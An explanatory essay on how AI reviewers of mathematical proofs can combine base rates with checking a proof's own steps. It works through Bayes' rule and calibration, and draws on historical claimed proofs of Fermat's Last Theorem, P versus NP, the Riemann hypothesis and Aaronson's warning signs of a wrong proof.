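# How much should AI reviewers weigh base rates against checking the proof itself?

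## What is an AI reviewer asked to judge when a famous problem is claimed solved?

On 20 November 2026, two proofs of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared within hours of each other. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released one as 17 million lines of code, which a computer had checked by the next day; the other was a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Both were claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, and such claims appear every year and are almost all wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

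Anyone judging a claim like this has two kinds of evidence. One is the base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out right. The other comes from object-level checking, which means judging the proof by reading its steps, without regard to who wrote it or how such claims usually fare. A reviewer who went by the base rate alone would have dismissed both proofs that day and been wrong about at least one. The reviewer is increasingly an AI reviewer, meaning a language model, or a system built on one, that judges whether a proof is correct. How it should combine the two kinds of evidence depends a good deal on exactly what it is asked to do.

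### Proofs and referees

A proof is a series of statements that ends in the theorem. Each statement is an assumption, an established result, or something that follows from earlier statements by valid reasoning. One error can be enough to break the proof. *ReasFlow*, a 2026 paper on AI agents for applied mathematics, gives a missing inequality and a miscalculated coefficient as examples of flaws that can invalidate an entire contribution.

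In practice nobody writes out every link. Authors leave out whatever they expect specialists to supply, so a reader has to decide whether an omission is harmless, whether the author needs to fill it, or whether it hides a step that is false. A referee is an expert whom a journal asks to do this before it publishes a paper. (Referees also advise on whether the result is interesting enough to print, which is a separate matter.)

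Checking a claimed proof of a famous problem is slow work. The mathematician Brian Conrad had studied Masullo's draft closely for months and given extensive feedback before Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, made it public with the comment that it was so far looking good. Conrad was not reviewing for a journal, but he was doing much the same work, and the later reports of problems show that even a careful expert reading leaves some doubt. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the Riemann hypothesis, allows for that doubt by requiring publication in a qualifying peer-reviewed journal, then at least two years of scrutiny, and broad acceptance among mathematicians, as the news agency IANS (2026) reports.

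### What AI reviewers get to work with

The easiest job is grading a proof with a reference solution, and much of that job is comparing the two. In the "Full" setting of *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a competition problem, a candidate proof, a known correct solution and a marking scheme, and returns a grade from 0 to 7. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) withholds the problem's marking scheme but keeps the reference solution, and counts a grade of 6 or more as a pass.

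Without the reference solution and the marking scheme, the model has to do the mathematics itself. Ospanov and colleagues call this the "Blind" setting. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had models read competition proofs this way and label each one correct or incorrect, with an explanation. In one failure they describe, the model invents a justification that the proof lacks and then passes the proof, so it judges a repaired version instead of the one it was given.

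Besides reading a proof, an agent with tools can search the literature, run mechanical checks, or divide the work among several models. The agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) starts with every deduction marked open and marks one flawed only when it can point to an explicit flaw. It must also decide whether that flaw is a real mathematical error or a quibble about the text. OSVerify, a checking system that *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares to a careful and strict referee, assigns these jobs to different agents, one to propose errors and another to validate them. The reviewer in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses models from two different families to extract a paper's central mathematical statements and check the transcription, on the reasoning that models from different families are less likely to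 misread the same sign or exponent.

Some agents also run software that checks formal proofs, and the verdict then comes from the software. In Alpöge's case the formal language was Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein records that he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run four machine checks on Alpöge's files, and that all four finished without errors. Such checks are quite different from a language model reading an argument and approving it, as *Turing Agent* (2026) also notes. An AI reviewer may still have to judge whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, checks each proof mechanically and adds an AI review of that point, according to *Trustworthy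 Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026). Palomar's own policy is that this does not amount to expert review.

A famous open problem has no reference solution, so an AI reviewer of a written proof can't work as a grader and has to work as a reader or as an agent. Good results on competition problems are therefore less reassuring here. Grayzel's graders did well, but Grayzel explicitly does not claim that their performance transfers to reviewing without a reference.

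If a reviewer shows that a specific step is wrong, other people can check that step themselves instead of having to trust the reviewer's verdict. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests AI checkers on this harder task of locating errors, using research papers with known errors. A checker gets credit only if the location it gives matches that of the known error or lies within it.

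### True, correct, worth reading

People who ask whether someone has solved a famous problem often treat three questions as one: whether the statement is true, whether this proof of it is correct, and whether the proof is worth reading.

A conjecture can be very likely true even when a particular proof of it is probably wrong. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the solutions of a certain kind to one equation lie on a single line. *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026) notes that people had checked more than 12 trillion of these solutions and found every one on the line. No finite check can cover infinitely many cases, but this was strong evidence for the hypothesis, independent of any claimed proof. Someone in 2025 could reasonably have been 99% sure of the hypothesis while giving the next manuscript that claimed to prove it one chance in a thousand of being correct.

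A correct proof guarantees that the statement is true, so a counterexample to the statement shows that every proof of it is wrong, without anyone having to read it. But a true statement can have any number of wrong proofs, so whether a proof works depends on its own steps. A reader who was already 99% sure of the generalized hypothesis, and then learned from Alpöge's result that it was true, should have raised their probability that Masullo's draft was correct by a factor of 1/0.99, or about 1% of its previous value.

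The same confusion also arises in competition mathematics, where Ospanov and colleagues observe that a solution may reach the correct answer while containing logical gaps or unjustified claims. A reviewer that looks mainly at the conclusion will therefore pass bad proofs of true statements.

The question of whether a proof is worth reading can come up before or after anyone has checked it. Before, it is about how to use scarce expert time. A discussion in the archives of the Lean community (2026) quotes a research team as saying that language models generate candidate solutions easily, but few experts can judge them and each judgment takes substantial time. The team could not have evaluated its models' output on every open problem in its collection. Base rates help here, since a reader with one free month should probably spend it on the candidate most likely to be correct. But a reviewer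 that reports a decision not to read a proof as a finding that the proof is wrong misleads its user.

A correct proof can still give its readers little understanding. Alpöge's attempts to get readable text out of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he released only the code. Before the checks were finished, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, predicted that mathematicians would probably accept a verified proof before anyone fully understood it. That bothers people who agree with the mathematician Bill Thurston, whom Bessis quotes in *The fall of the theorem economy*: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." But being hard to understand doesn't make a proof incorrect, so an AI reviewer that marks a proof down for being ugly or exhausting should keep that complaint separate from its verdict.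 *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) also treats quality as something beyond correctness when it evaluates proofs by language models.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a base rate with a reviewer's verdict, and it is simplest in odds. Odds compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 1 in 5 is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

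$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the odds that the proof is correct before anyone reads it, and they usually come from a base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the proof is correct than if it is wrong. The posterior is the probability that the proof is correct given the evidence, and it is calculated from the posterior odds.

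If an AI reviewer passes a proof, the likelihood ratio of that evidence is the reviewer's true accept rate (the share of correct proofs it passes) divided by its false accept rate (the share of wrong proofs it passes).

Suppose 1 in 1,000 claimed proofs in some class is correct (an illustrative number, not a measured rate), and a reviewer accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones. The prior odds that a proof is correct are 1 to 999, and the likelihood ratio for an acceptance is 90/10 = 9. The posterior odds are 9 to 999, or 1 to 111. Acceptance therefore raises the probability that a proof is correct from 0.1% to about 0.9%, so an accepted proof is still almost certainly wrong.

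Counting cases gives the same answer and may be more convincing. Out of 100,000 such claims, 100 are correct, and the reviewer passes 90 of them. The other 99,900 are wrong, and it passes 9,990 of those. The reviewer's precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct, is therefore 90 out of 10,080, or about 0.9%. For an accepted proof in this class to have even odds of being correct, the reviewer would need a likelihood ratio of 999. If it still accepted 90% of correct proofs, it could accept only about 0.09% of wrong ones, or one in 1,100.

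The arithmetic is only as accurate as its rates, and those rates apply to a reviewer reading a particular kind of proof. A reviewer that catches nine in ten wrong proofs by amateurs may well catch a smaller share of those by professional number theorists, whose mistakes are probably harder to see.

### False acceptance and false dismissal

A reviewer can err by passing a wrong proof (a false acceptance) or failing a correct one (a false dismissal). The false reject rate is the share of correct proofs that a reviewer fails. It equals 100% minus the true accept rate, so it is 10% in the example. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous here. Grayzel calls passing a wrong proof a "false positive", while Naik and colleagues call it a "false negative" because they are trying to detect errors.

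False acceptance mostly hurts people who rely on the verdict, such as experts who spend weeks on a manuscript because a reviewer passed it and anyone who builds on the result. The error can spread quickly in automated research. *Turing Agent* describes a system called Danus, in which parallel AI workers share a graph of established facts and a language model reviews the entries. If that model accepts a false lemma, all the other workers can use it as a premise.

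A false dismissal first harms the author, and an author without a reputation or well-placed friends has few ways to appeal. It also harms everyone who could have used the theorem. False dismissals are harder to notice than false acceptances. People who use a wrongly accepted result may run into the mistake, but few people go back to a dismissed manuscript, so a reviewer's track record will probably understate its false dismissals.

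Counting mistakes is a bad way to weigh false acceptances against false dismissals. In the example, the reviewer makes 9,990 false acceptances and 10 false dismissals, so about 90% of its verdicts are right. A reviewer that rejected everything would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss every correct proof. Real evaluations can have a milder form of this problem. On a sample of 200 olympiad proofs in Grayzel's August 2026 paper, a judge that failed everything would have agreed with the human graders 71.5% of the time. High accuracy can also hide false acceptances. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's GPT-5 failed 41 of 48 wrong proofs and passed the other 7, so most of its verdicts were right even though every proof it passed was wrong.

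### Calibration

Many AI reviewers can state a confidence along with a verdict. A reviewer is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its judgments prove right, so about 80% of the proofs it gives an 80% chance of being correct are correct. A well-calibrated reviewer may still be unable to tell good proofs from bad. One that gave every claim in the example a 0.1% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the correct ones.

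Calibration also depends on the mix of proofs. About 30% of the olympiad proofs in Grayzel's sample were passes. If a reviewer with the example's accept rates accepted a proof from a set like that, the odds that the proof was correct would rise from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of about 79%. Someone tuning the reviewer on those proofs might reasonably teach it to report 79% whenever it accepts one. If it then accepted a claim from the class where 1 in 1,000 is correct and again reported 79%, its stated confidence would be nearly ninety times too high.

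## How often have claimed proofs of famous problems been right?

The figure of 1 in 1,000 in the worked example was only an illustration. People have kept counts for a few famous problems, and most of those counts included no correct proofs up to the end of 2025. But hardly any of these people were trying to measure a rate, and several correct proofs went unrecognized among the wrong ones for months or years.

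### What people have counted

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient problems: squaring the circle (constructing, with ruler and compass, a square with the same area as a given circle), trisecting an angle and doubling a cube. Its main reason was that, according to the Academy, nobody who had sent in a solution in more than seventy years had understood the nature of the problem or its difficulty. Nobody had yet proved that the constructions were impossible. Pierre Wantzel did so for the angle and the cube in 1837, and Ferdinand von Lindemann for the circle in 1882. So the Academy was acting on a base rate alone, and it turned out to have missed no correct solutions by doing so. It didn't say how many submissions it had received, so we know only that none of a great many succeeded.

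The best-known collections of failed proofs are even less useful as statistics. Augustus De Morgan's *A Budget of Paradoxes* (1872) surveys books that contradict accepted opinion, many by circle squarers and most from De Morgan's own library. Underwood Dudley collected the work of modern angle trisectors in *A Budget of Trisections* (1987) and of a wider range of cranks in *Mathematical Cranks* (1992). Dudley chose items because they were wrong, so his collections could not include a correct proof. Wantzel's theorem also shows that no ruler-and-compass method can trisect every angle, so the chance that a claimed one is correct is zero. Both writers describe well what failed proofs tend to look like, which is useful for the later discussion of warning signs.

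Fermat's Last Theorem gives a better estimate, because there was a prize for proving it and entries had to be registered. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Paul Wolfskehl left 100,000 marks for a proof, and the academy in Göttingen, which announced the prize in 1908, registered 621 entries in the first year. By the 1970s the mathematician F. Schlichting, who answered the letters, reported about three metres of correspondence but gave no total. The academy's secretary sent back complete nonsense at once and passed on anything that looked like mathematics. Andrew Wiles collected the prize in 1997. With one success among 621 entries from the first year and an unknown number from the next ninety, the success rate was at most about 1 in 600 and probably well under 1 in 1,000. Wiles's proof would itself count as a failure if claims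 were judged as first made, because the version he announced in June 1993 had a serious gap, which he repaired with Richard Taylor in September 1994.

The other useful count concerns P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts expect the answer to be no, written P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list of papers that claimed to settle the question. It has 116 entries from 1986 to 2016, of which 61 are for P = NP, 49 for P ≠ NP and 6 for something else, such as that the question is undecidable. We can tell without reading the papers that at least 49 are wrong, since P can't both equal NP and differ from it. By the end of 2025, none of the 116 had been accepted as correct. The list includes journal articles and serious attempts along with amateur ones, but it leaves out attempts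 sent privately to experts and any made after 2016.

The list of 116 failures is good evidence against a success rate of 10%, but almost no evidence for preferring 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. If 2.5% of such claims were correct, a run of 116 failures would still happen about one time in twenty. At 1 in 1,000, it would happen 89% of the time. These calculations treat the claims as independent, which they aren't, because some authors try repeatedly. Anyone who quotes a very low success rate for P versus NP is relying on more than the list, usually on a view about how hard the problem is.

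Because of this experience, three journals of the Association for Computing Machinery let an author submit only one paper in any 24 months that claims to resolve P versus NP or a related old question. Unlike the Academy, they still read the first such paper. Allender (2025), who used to edit one of the journals, describes the rule in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem*.

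Proofs in ordinary published mathematics are right far more often than claimed proofs of famous problems. Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, estimates that about a third of published, refereed papers contain an incorrect proof or theorem. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one careful reader, George Bergman, who had written 51 reviews when Lamport saw them. Older counts don't give the total number of papers, so they can't be turned into error rates. For example, the sociologist Greiffenhagen cites a 1935 catalogue by Maurice Lecat of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Many such errors do little damage. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, concludes from mostly anecdotal evidence that flawed proofs of true statements are much more common than false statements. A reviewer would be badly wrong to use the same base rate for published theorems and for claims to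 have solved famous problems. If Lamport's estimate is roughly right, a random published theorem has perhaps a two in three chance of a correct proof, while a random claim to have settled P versus NP has had a chance near zero.

In between there are only guesses. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible*, a 2011 blog post, puts the chance that a big claim from an unlikely source is correct at 5% at best, before anyone has looked at it. The post gives no data for this figure, which is fifty times the rate in the worked example.

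### Failures by respected authors

Most of these counts are dominated by amateurs, so the base rate should surely be somewhat higher when the author is an established expert, as Wiles was. But experts have failed often enough, and sometimes for long enough, that it should still be far below the rate for ordinary papers.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. Kempe's method frees up a colour by swapping two colours along a chain of regions. In the hardest case it makes two such swaps, and each works alone, but making the first can stop the second from working. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer and a method developed from Kempe's. The mistake probably survived longer because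 the theorem was true, so nobody could find a map that needed five colours.

Michael Atiyah, who had won both a Fields Medal and an Abel Prize, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in September 2018, when he was 89. Experts did not accept the written proof, which ran to about five pages and took the properties of its central function from another of his unpublished manuscripts.

In August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, circulated a 103-page manuscript claiming to prove that P ≠ NP. Within days, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson publicly offered to add $200,000 if Deolalikar won the million-dollar Clay prize for it. In *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t*, Aaronson admitted he had not studied the manuscript in detail, and praised it as well written and competent about the history of the problem. One reader calculated that if expressing his opinion this forcefully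 was worth about $100 to Aaronson, the offer implied at most a 0.05% chance of losing. Aaronson replied, "If I were a Bayesian rationalist, I'm sure I'd agree with you!" Another reader in the thread put Deolalikar's chance of winning the prize at 10%, 200 times that limit.

The experts who did study the manuscript needed about a week. Aaronson gives two reasons why the proof failed in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*. One is that Deolalikar's argument depended on the shape of the set of solutions to a hard problem, and some easy problems have solution sets with much the same shape. The other is that Neil Immerman found critical flaws in the part that used mathematical logic.

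Aaronson clarified in *The ethics of scientific betting* that his $200,000 offer covered only Deolalikar's claim and ran until the start of 2019. People sometimes attach it to the proof that Norbert Blum of the University of Bonn claimed in August 2017, but Aaronson declined to repeat the offer then because it had failed to stop people asking. Blum was a more formidable author than Deolalikar. For over thirty years he had held the record for a lower bound on the size of general circuits, the kind of result that a proof of P ≠ NP needs. Lipton and Regan (2017), in *On the Edge of Eclipses and P=NP*, noted that his 38-page paper passed "many filters of seriousness", including an explanation of how the proof got past the known barriers.

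Blum's proof that P ≠ NP failed anyway. A circuit here is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes a yes-or-no answer. In the 1980s Alexander Razborov had proved that some problems need enormous circuits when NOT gates are forbidden. Blum's central theorem claimed that a large family of such proofs carries over to circuits with NOT gates, which would give P ≠ NP. But Éva Tardos had constructed a function to which the 1980s methods apply, so it needs enormous circuits without NOT gates, yet it has small circuits with them. Blum's theorem would imply that this function needs large circuits even with NOT gates, which is a contradiction. Readers raised this objection within days of the paper's appearance, and Lipton and Regan recorded on 22 August that others had verified it. An anonymous commenter called "vloodin" traced the fault to a step in the proof of the central theorem. On 30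 August Blum replaced the paper with a notice that began "The proof is wrong", and in October he explained the mistake. In a later version, *On the Approximation Method and the P versus NP Problem* (2017), he thanks Stasys Jukna for discussions "after my mistake".

Aaronson (2017), in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, gives two reasons for having been confident from the start that Blum's proof was wrong. The first is the base rate. Experts groan at a new claim because they know the history, without knowing of any error. Aaronson joked about a website that would judge any P versus NP paper with a "secret algorithm", which presumably always answers that the proof is wrong. The second reason is mathematical. The 1980s results were possible only because circuits without NOT gates are so weak at the problems in question, so a small adjustment to the same methods was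 very unlikely to work on stronger circuits. Aaronson's odds of 10,000 to 1 were against that particular route working. Much of what looked like a snap judgment from history was a judgment about Blum's approach, which Aaronson knew the area well enough to make quickly.

Peer review did worse than the blogs in 2025, when the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published *SAT requires exhaustive search*, in which Xu and Zhou claimed a result stronger than P ≠ NP. One of the two was a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal. Chavrimootoo, He and colleagues had criticised an earlier version in December 2023, in *Evaluating the Claims of "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*. Eric Allender and Ryan Williams then found that the main theorem contradicts known results. Xu and Zhou claimed that solving a certain class of problems with $n$ variables, each of which can take $d$ values, requires more than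 about $d^{cn}$ steps for every constant $c$ below 1, even when each condition involves only two variables. Williams had published an algorithm for that two-variable case two decades earlier that takes about $d^{0.8n}$ steps.

Xu and Zhou replied that this algorithm doesn't count because it uses a great deal of memory. Allender answered that their theorem has no condition about memory. The editor-in-chief found no evidence of misconduct and so declined to retract the paper. The journal instead printed Allender and Williams's *Comment on “SAT requires exhaustive search”* (2026), whose main objection is that the proof rests on an unwarranted assumption about how every possible algorithm must work.

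The paper also had an appendix of warm testimonials. Readers of Allender's post quoted its reference to more than thirty experts, including Gregory Chaitin, to whom it attributed the words "truly revolutionary". When Allender asked him, Chaitin said he had not read the paper and complained that he had been quoted out of context. An endorsement is evidence only if the endorser has checked the proof, which is easiest to find out by asking.

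### Correct proofs that met doubt

Nobody has counted how often correct proofs are wrongly dismissed. The known cases show at least that it happens to proofs of important results, and that the doubters often had reasonable grounds.

Kurt Heegner, a radio engineer and private scholar in Berlin, published a proof in 1952 of a conjecture that goes back to Gauss. Whole numbers split into primes in only one way, and the conjecture says that exactly nine of the number systems built by adding the square root of a negative whole number share this property. Number theorists thought the proof had a serious gap, partly because it relied on statements in an old textbook by Heinrich Weber, and mostly ignored it. Heegner died in 1965, before Alan Baker and Harold Stark gave accepted proofs in 1966 and 1967. Experts including Stark reread Heegner's paper only after that, and found it essentially correct,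 with a small gap that was easy to fill.

Roger Apéry's proof that the sum $1 + 1/2^3 + 1/3^3 + \dots$ is irrational, or not a ratio of whole numbers, was widely doubted at first but turned out to be right. Euler had worked on this number in the eighteenth century. Apéry, then 61, presented his proof in a lecture in Marseille in June 1978. Alfred van der Poorten, who wrote the best-known account of the episode, recalled that the lecture sounded like a string of unlikely assertions and turned general scepticism into "rank disbelief". But Henri Cohen thought the assertions might be true. An evening going through the details persuaded van der Poorten and Hendrik Lenstra, although none of the three could work out one critical step. By August they had the missing step, and Cohen presented the full proof at a congress in Helsinki. A few people checking the details had resolved the doubt in about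 two months.

Louis de Branges had announced important results that turned out to be wrong, so few colleagues wanted to spend time on the manuscript of several hundred pages in which he claimed, in 1984, to prove the Bieberbach conjecture, a 1916 problem about the size of the coefficients of certain functions. A seminar in Leningrad checked the proof over several weeks that spring and confirmed it, and it was then condensed into a short paper. De Branges later claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis as well, but mathematicians did not accept that proof. A reviewer who relied on his track record would have been wrong about the Bieberbach proof but right about the later claim.

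The most recent case is probably also the most awkward for anyone who judges proofs by their appearance. Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality in 2014. In its simplest form, the inequality concerns darts that scatter around the centre of a board according to a bell curve. If two target shapes are convex and symmetric about that centre, the chance of a dart landing in both is at least the product of the chances of it landing in each. Experts had been trying to prove this for decades. Royen used fairly elementary methods, typed the paper in Microsoft Word and published it in an obscure journal. Donald Richards, a statistician who had worked on the problem for years, saw almost at once that the proof was right, but most of the field took little notice for a year or more.

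A little-known mathematician's proof can still be accepted quickly. In April 2013 Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had published very little, sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. No one had previously proved this for any fixed number. The journal accepted the paper in about five weeks. The main reason seems to be that experts already knew what was missing. In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had shown that it would be enough to prove a slightly stronger theorem than the known one about how primes are distributed among arithmetic progressions. Zhang proved a restricted version of that stronger theorem and showed that it was sufficient. The referees therefore knew which step was crucial. They had spent their careers on the tools it used, and the paper was written clearly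 enough for them to see how Zhang had overcome the difficulty that stopped others.

In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast and certain test for whether a number is prime. Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, recalls finding it plausible straight away. Asked why, Aaronson said it had a big new idea that nobody was likely to have had earlier, because the area it came from had only recently attracted serious work. Another commenter added that Agrawal had published a related randomised test a few years before.

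Experts couldn't quickly see which known obstacle Heegner, Apéry and Royen had removed, because their methods were old-fashioned or came from an unexpected direction. The proofs that won quick acceptance made this clear. That explains the difference better than fame does, since being a professor did little to get de Branges's proof attention, and Zhang's was accepted quickly although he was little known.

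### Ten signs of a wrong proof

Aaronson's post of January 2008 gives ten signs for deciding in ten minutes whether a long solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He deliberately ignores the author's identity and uses only the text. Two years later he advised against considering credentials at all, because doing so had led to disastrous mistakes. The ten signs mix two kinds of evidence, and the difference between them matters more now that a language model can rewrite any manuscript in an afternoon.

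| Sign, shortened | What it concerns | Can a rewrite by AI remove it and leave the proof just as wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not written in TeX, the standard typesetting system | Presentation | Yes |
| 2. The authors misunderstand the question | Content | No, the theorem is still the wrong one |
| 3. The approach would also prove something much stronger, maybe false | Content | No |
| 4. The approach conflicts with a known impossibility result | Content | No |
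| 5. A firm claim in the abstract fades to "seems to work" | Mostly presentation | Yes |
| 6. Technicalities without a new idea | Content, but a matter of judgment | Partly |
| 7. No use of earlier work | Both | The citations, yes |
| 8. Pages of standard material | Presentation | Yes |
| 9. Talk of practical or philosophical importance | Presentation | Yes |
| 10. Techniques too weak for the problem | Content, but a matter of judgment | Partly |

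Presentation signs, such as not using TeX, work by correlation. When a reader asked what TeX had to do with truth, Aaronson guessed that people who can't be bothered to learn a subject's tools often can't be bothered to learn the subject either. In the original post, he estimated from impression, not a count, that this sign catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. He named two exceptions, the physicists David Deutsch and Lov Grover. Readers added the geometer Cliff Taubes, and Royen would later have been another.

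If 40% of wrong proofs are in TeX, and every correct one is, then TeX has a likelihood ratio of 100/40, or 2.5, which raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 400. The absence of TeX is stronger evidence. If 5% of correct proofs instead lacked it (a made-up figure), the ratio would be 5/60 and the odds that the proof is correct would fall twelvefold. Checking for TeX was a reasonable way to decide how to spend ten minutes in 2008, though it would have ranked Royen's proof near the bottom.

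Signs 3 and 4 are different because they are arguments about the proof itself. Suppose someone claims to show that no fast method exists for 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. A closely related problem, 2SAT, has two variables per condition and a well-known fast method. A reader can therefore replace 3SAT with 2SAT throughout the claimed proof and see whether any step breaks. If none does, the same reasoning would prove that 2SAT has no fast method, which is false, so the reader can conclude that at least one step is wrong in both versions without knowing which.

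Looking for a conflict between a claimed proof and a known result is a way of checking the proof itself, and it takes much less work than reading every line. A correct proof can't imply something false, so a real conflict has a likelihood ratio of zero and rules the proof out, however favourable the prior. In practice, the ratio is only as small as the reader's chance of seeing a conflict where there is none. Aaronson spent four months proving a lower bound for quantum computers, and describes getting some of that time back by rejecting, without reading them, papers that violated it.

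The check has worked on real claims. *Critique of Feinstein's Proof that P is not Equal to NP* (Sabo, Schmitt and Silverman, 2007) used Craig Alan Feinstein's reasoning to "prove" that a trivial problem is hard. Feinstein had in effect judged a problem difficult because a more difficult problem could be used to solve it, which is like calling addition hard because a supercomputer can do it. By 2010 Aaronson called the 2SAT question and its relatives probably the most important test for claimed proofs of P ≠ NP, and could not think of an attempt that had passed it.

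If that is roughly true, then passing the test should also count for a lot. Say that only 1 wrong proof in 50 passes. Passing then multiplies a proof's odds of being right by 50, compared with 2.5 for using TeX. This holds only if the proof actually passes, and authors can produce an answer that only sounds like one. A commenter on the 2008 post recalled reviewing a proof whose author insisted that the key lemma held for 3SAT but failed for 2SAT, because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. The lemma therefore assumed that 3SAT has no fast algorithm, which was what the proof was supposed to show.

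Signs 6 and 10 also concern content, but they predict that a proof will fail rather than identify an error. Aaronson calls the tenth, that the techniques seem too weak for the problem, the slipperiest sign but often decisive. He compares such a proof to a friend who drives you around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then says you are in Beijing. The comparison is usually fair, but the sign would also have counted against Royen, whose methods were elementary, and against Apéry. One reader thought the primality test showed signs 6, 7 and 10, though Aaronson disagreed. A reviewer can use the tenth sign as a reason to read a proof later, but using it to call the proof wrong only applies the base rate for proofs with similar techniques.

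### Local and global errors

In a short essay, *On "local" and "global" errors in mathematical papers, and how to detect them*, Terence Tao distinguishes errors in a particular step from errors in the overall strategy, which is a helpful way to describe what signs 3 and 4 detect. A local error is a line that doesn't follow from the lines before it, and a reader finds it by reading closely. A reader finds a global error by considering the argument as a whole and seeing that, if it worked, it would prove too much or would get past a known obstacle without containing anything that could account for it.

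Every wrong proof has a local error, because some line doesn't follow. If the error is purely local, the author may be able to fix it. But if the strategy can't work, fixing one line only moves the gap to another, and a referee can spend months on successive versions. Showing the author a false consequence of the strategy ends that cycle sooner and gives outsiders something they can verify without following the whole proof.

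The graph isomorphism problem is to decide whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. Nobody knows a method that is fast in the strict sense of running in polynomial time. On 2 January 2008 the mathematician Shmuel Friedland posted a paper claiming one, which prompted Aaronson's list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. Aaronson said he hadn't read the paper, and three commenters said it looked good. Aaronson first wrote that Friedland had found a bug and retracted the claim, then added a correction after hearing from László Babai, a leading expert on the problem. *On the graph isomorphism problem* (Friedland, 2008) credits Babai and three others with pointing out the error.

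Friedland tried to replace a complicated geometric shape, whose points encode possible matchings between the networks, with a simpler one described by a short list of linear conditions. If the two shapes were identical, standard methods would solve the problem quickly. Babai noticed that the same approach would apply equally to a harder question, whether one network contains a copy of another. That question is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would prove P = NP. Friedland's approach therefore showed sign 3 very clearly. This made it far less believable than a fast method for graph isomorphism alone would have been, though it was not a refutation, because nobody had shown that P ≠ NP. By 4 January Friedland was calling the key equality between the shapes "probably wrong". On 10 January, *A Family of Counter Examples to an Approach to Graph Isomorphism* (Cai, Lu and Xia, 2008) disproved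 the equality with explicit cases in which the two shapes differ.

Seven years later Babai announced a nearly fast method of his own. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), Harald Helfgott spent months studying it for a lecture and found a subtle error in one step, a procedure called "Split-or-Johnson". Babai repaired it within days. Checking the overall strategy would not have exposed the error, because the strategy was sound. Kempe's error also had to be found in the details of his proof. The four-colour theorem is true, so it has no false consequences that could have revealed the mistake, and someone had to notice that one colour swap could interfere with another.

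A content check can quickly reveal a global error in a proof, but it can't rule out local ones. Blum's paper shows that it can also miss a global error if the right case isn't tried. Blum knew that his method had to fail for some functions with small circuits, and he explained why the standard example, perfect matching, was no threat to his proof. Tardos's function, a less familiar example, posed the same danger, and the paper did not address it.

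### Which signs survive AI

A language model can typeset a manuscript in TeX, cut the padding and philosophy, remove every "seems to" and add a competent bibliography without improving the proof. Once most authors have that help, wrong and correct proofs look professional about equally often, so the likelihood ratio for looking professional drops from 2.5 to about 1. The ratio for looking amateurish is less certain. An amateurish look may still suggest that a proof is wrong, but it may also identify the few people who wrote the paper themselves, such as a retired statistician with an old copy of Word.

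Claimed proofs also arrive more often now. Aaronson wrote in 2025 that papers like Xu and Zhou's used to arrive every week and that "in the ChatGPT era" they come every day. Reviewers could never read them all closely, and the higher volume adds to the pressure to use a quick filter just as the easiest filters stop working. The next section covers whether AI has also changed the share of these papers that are correct.

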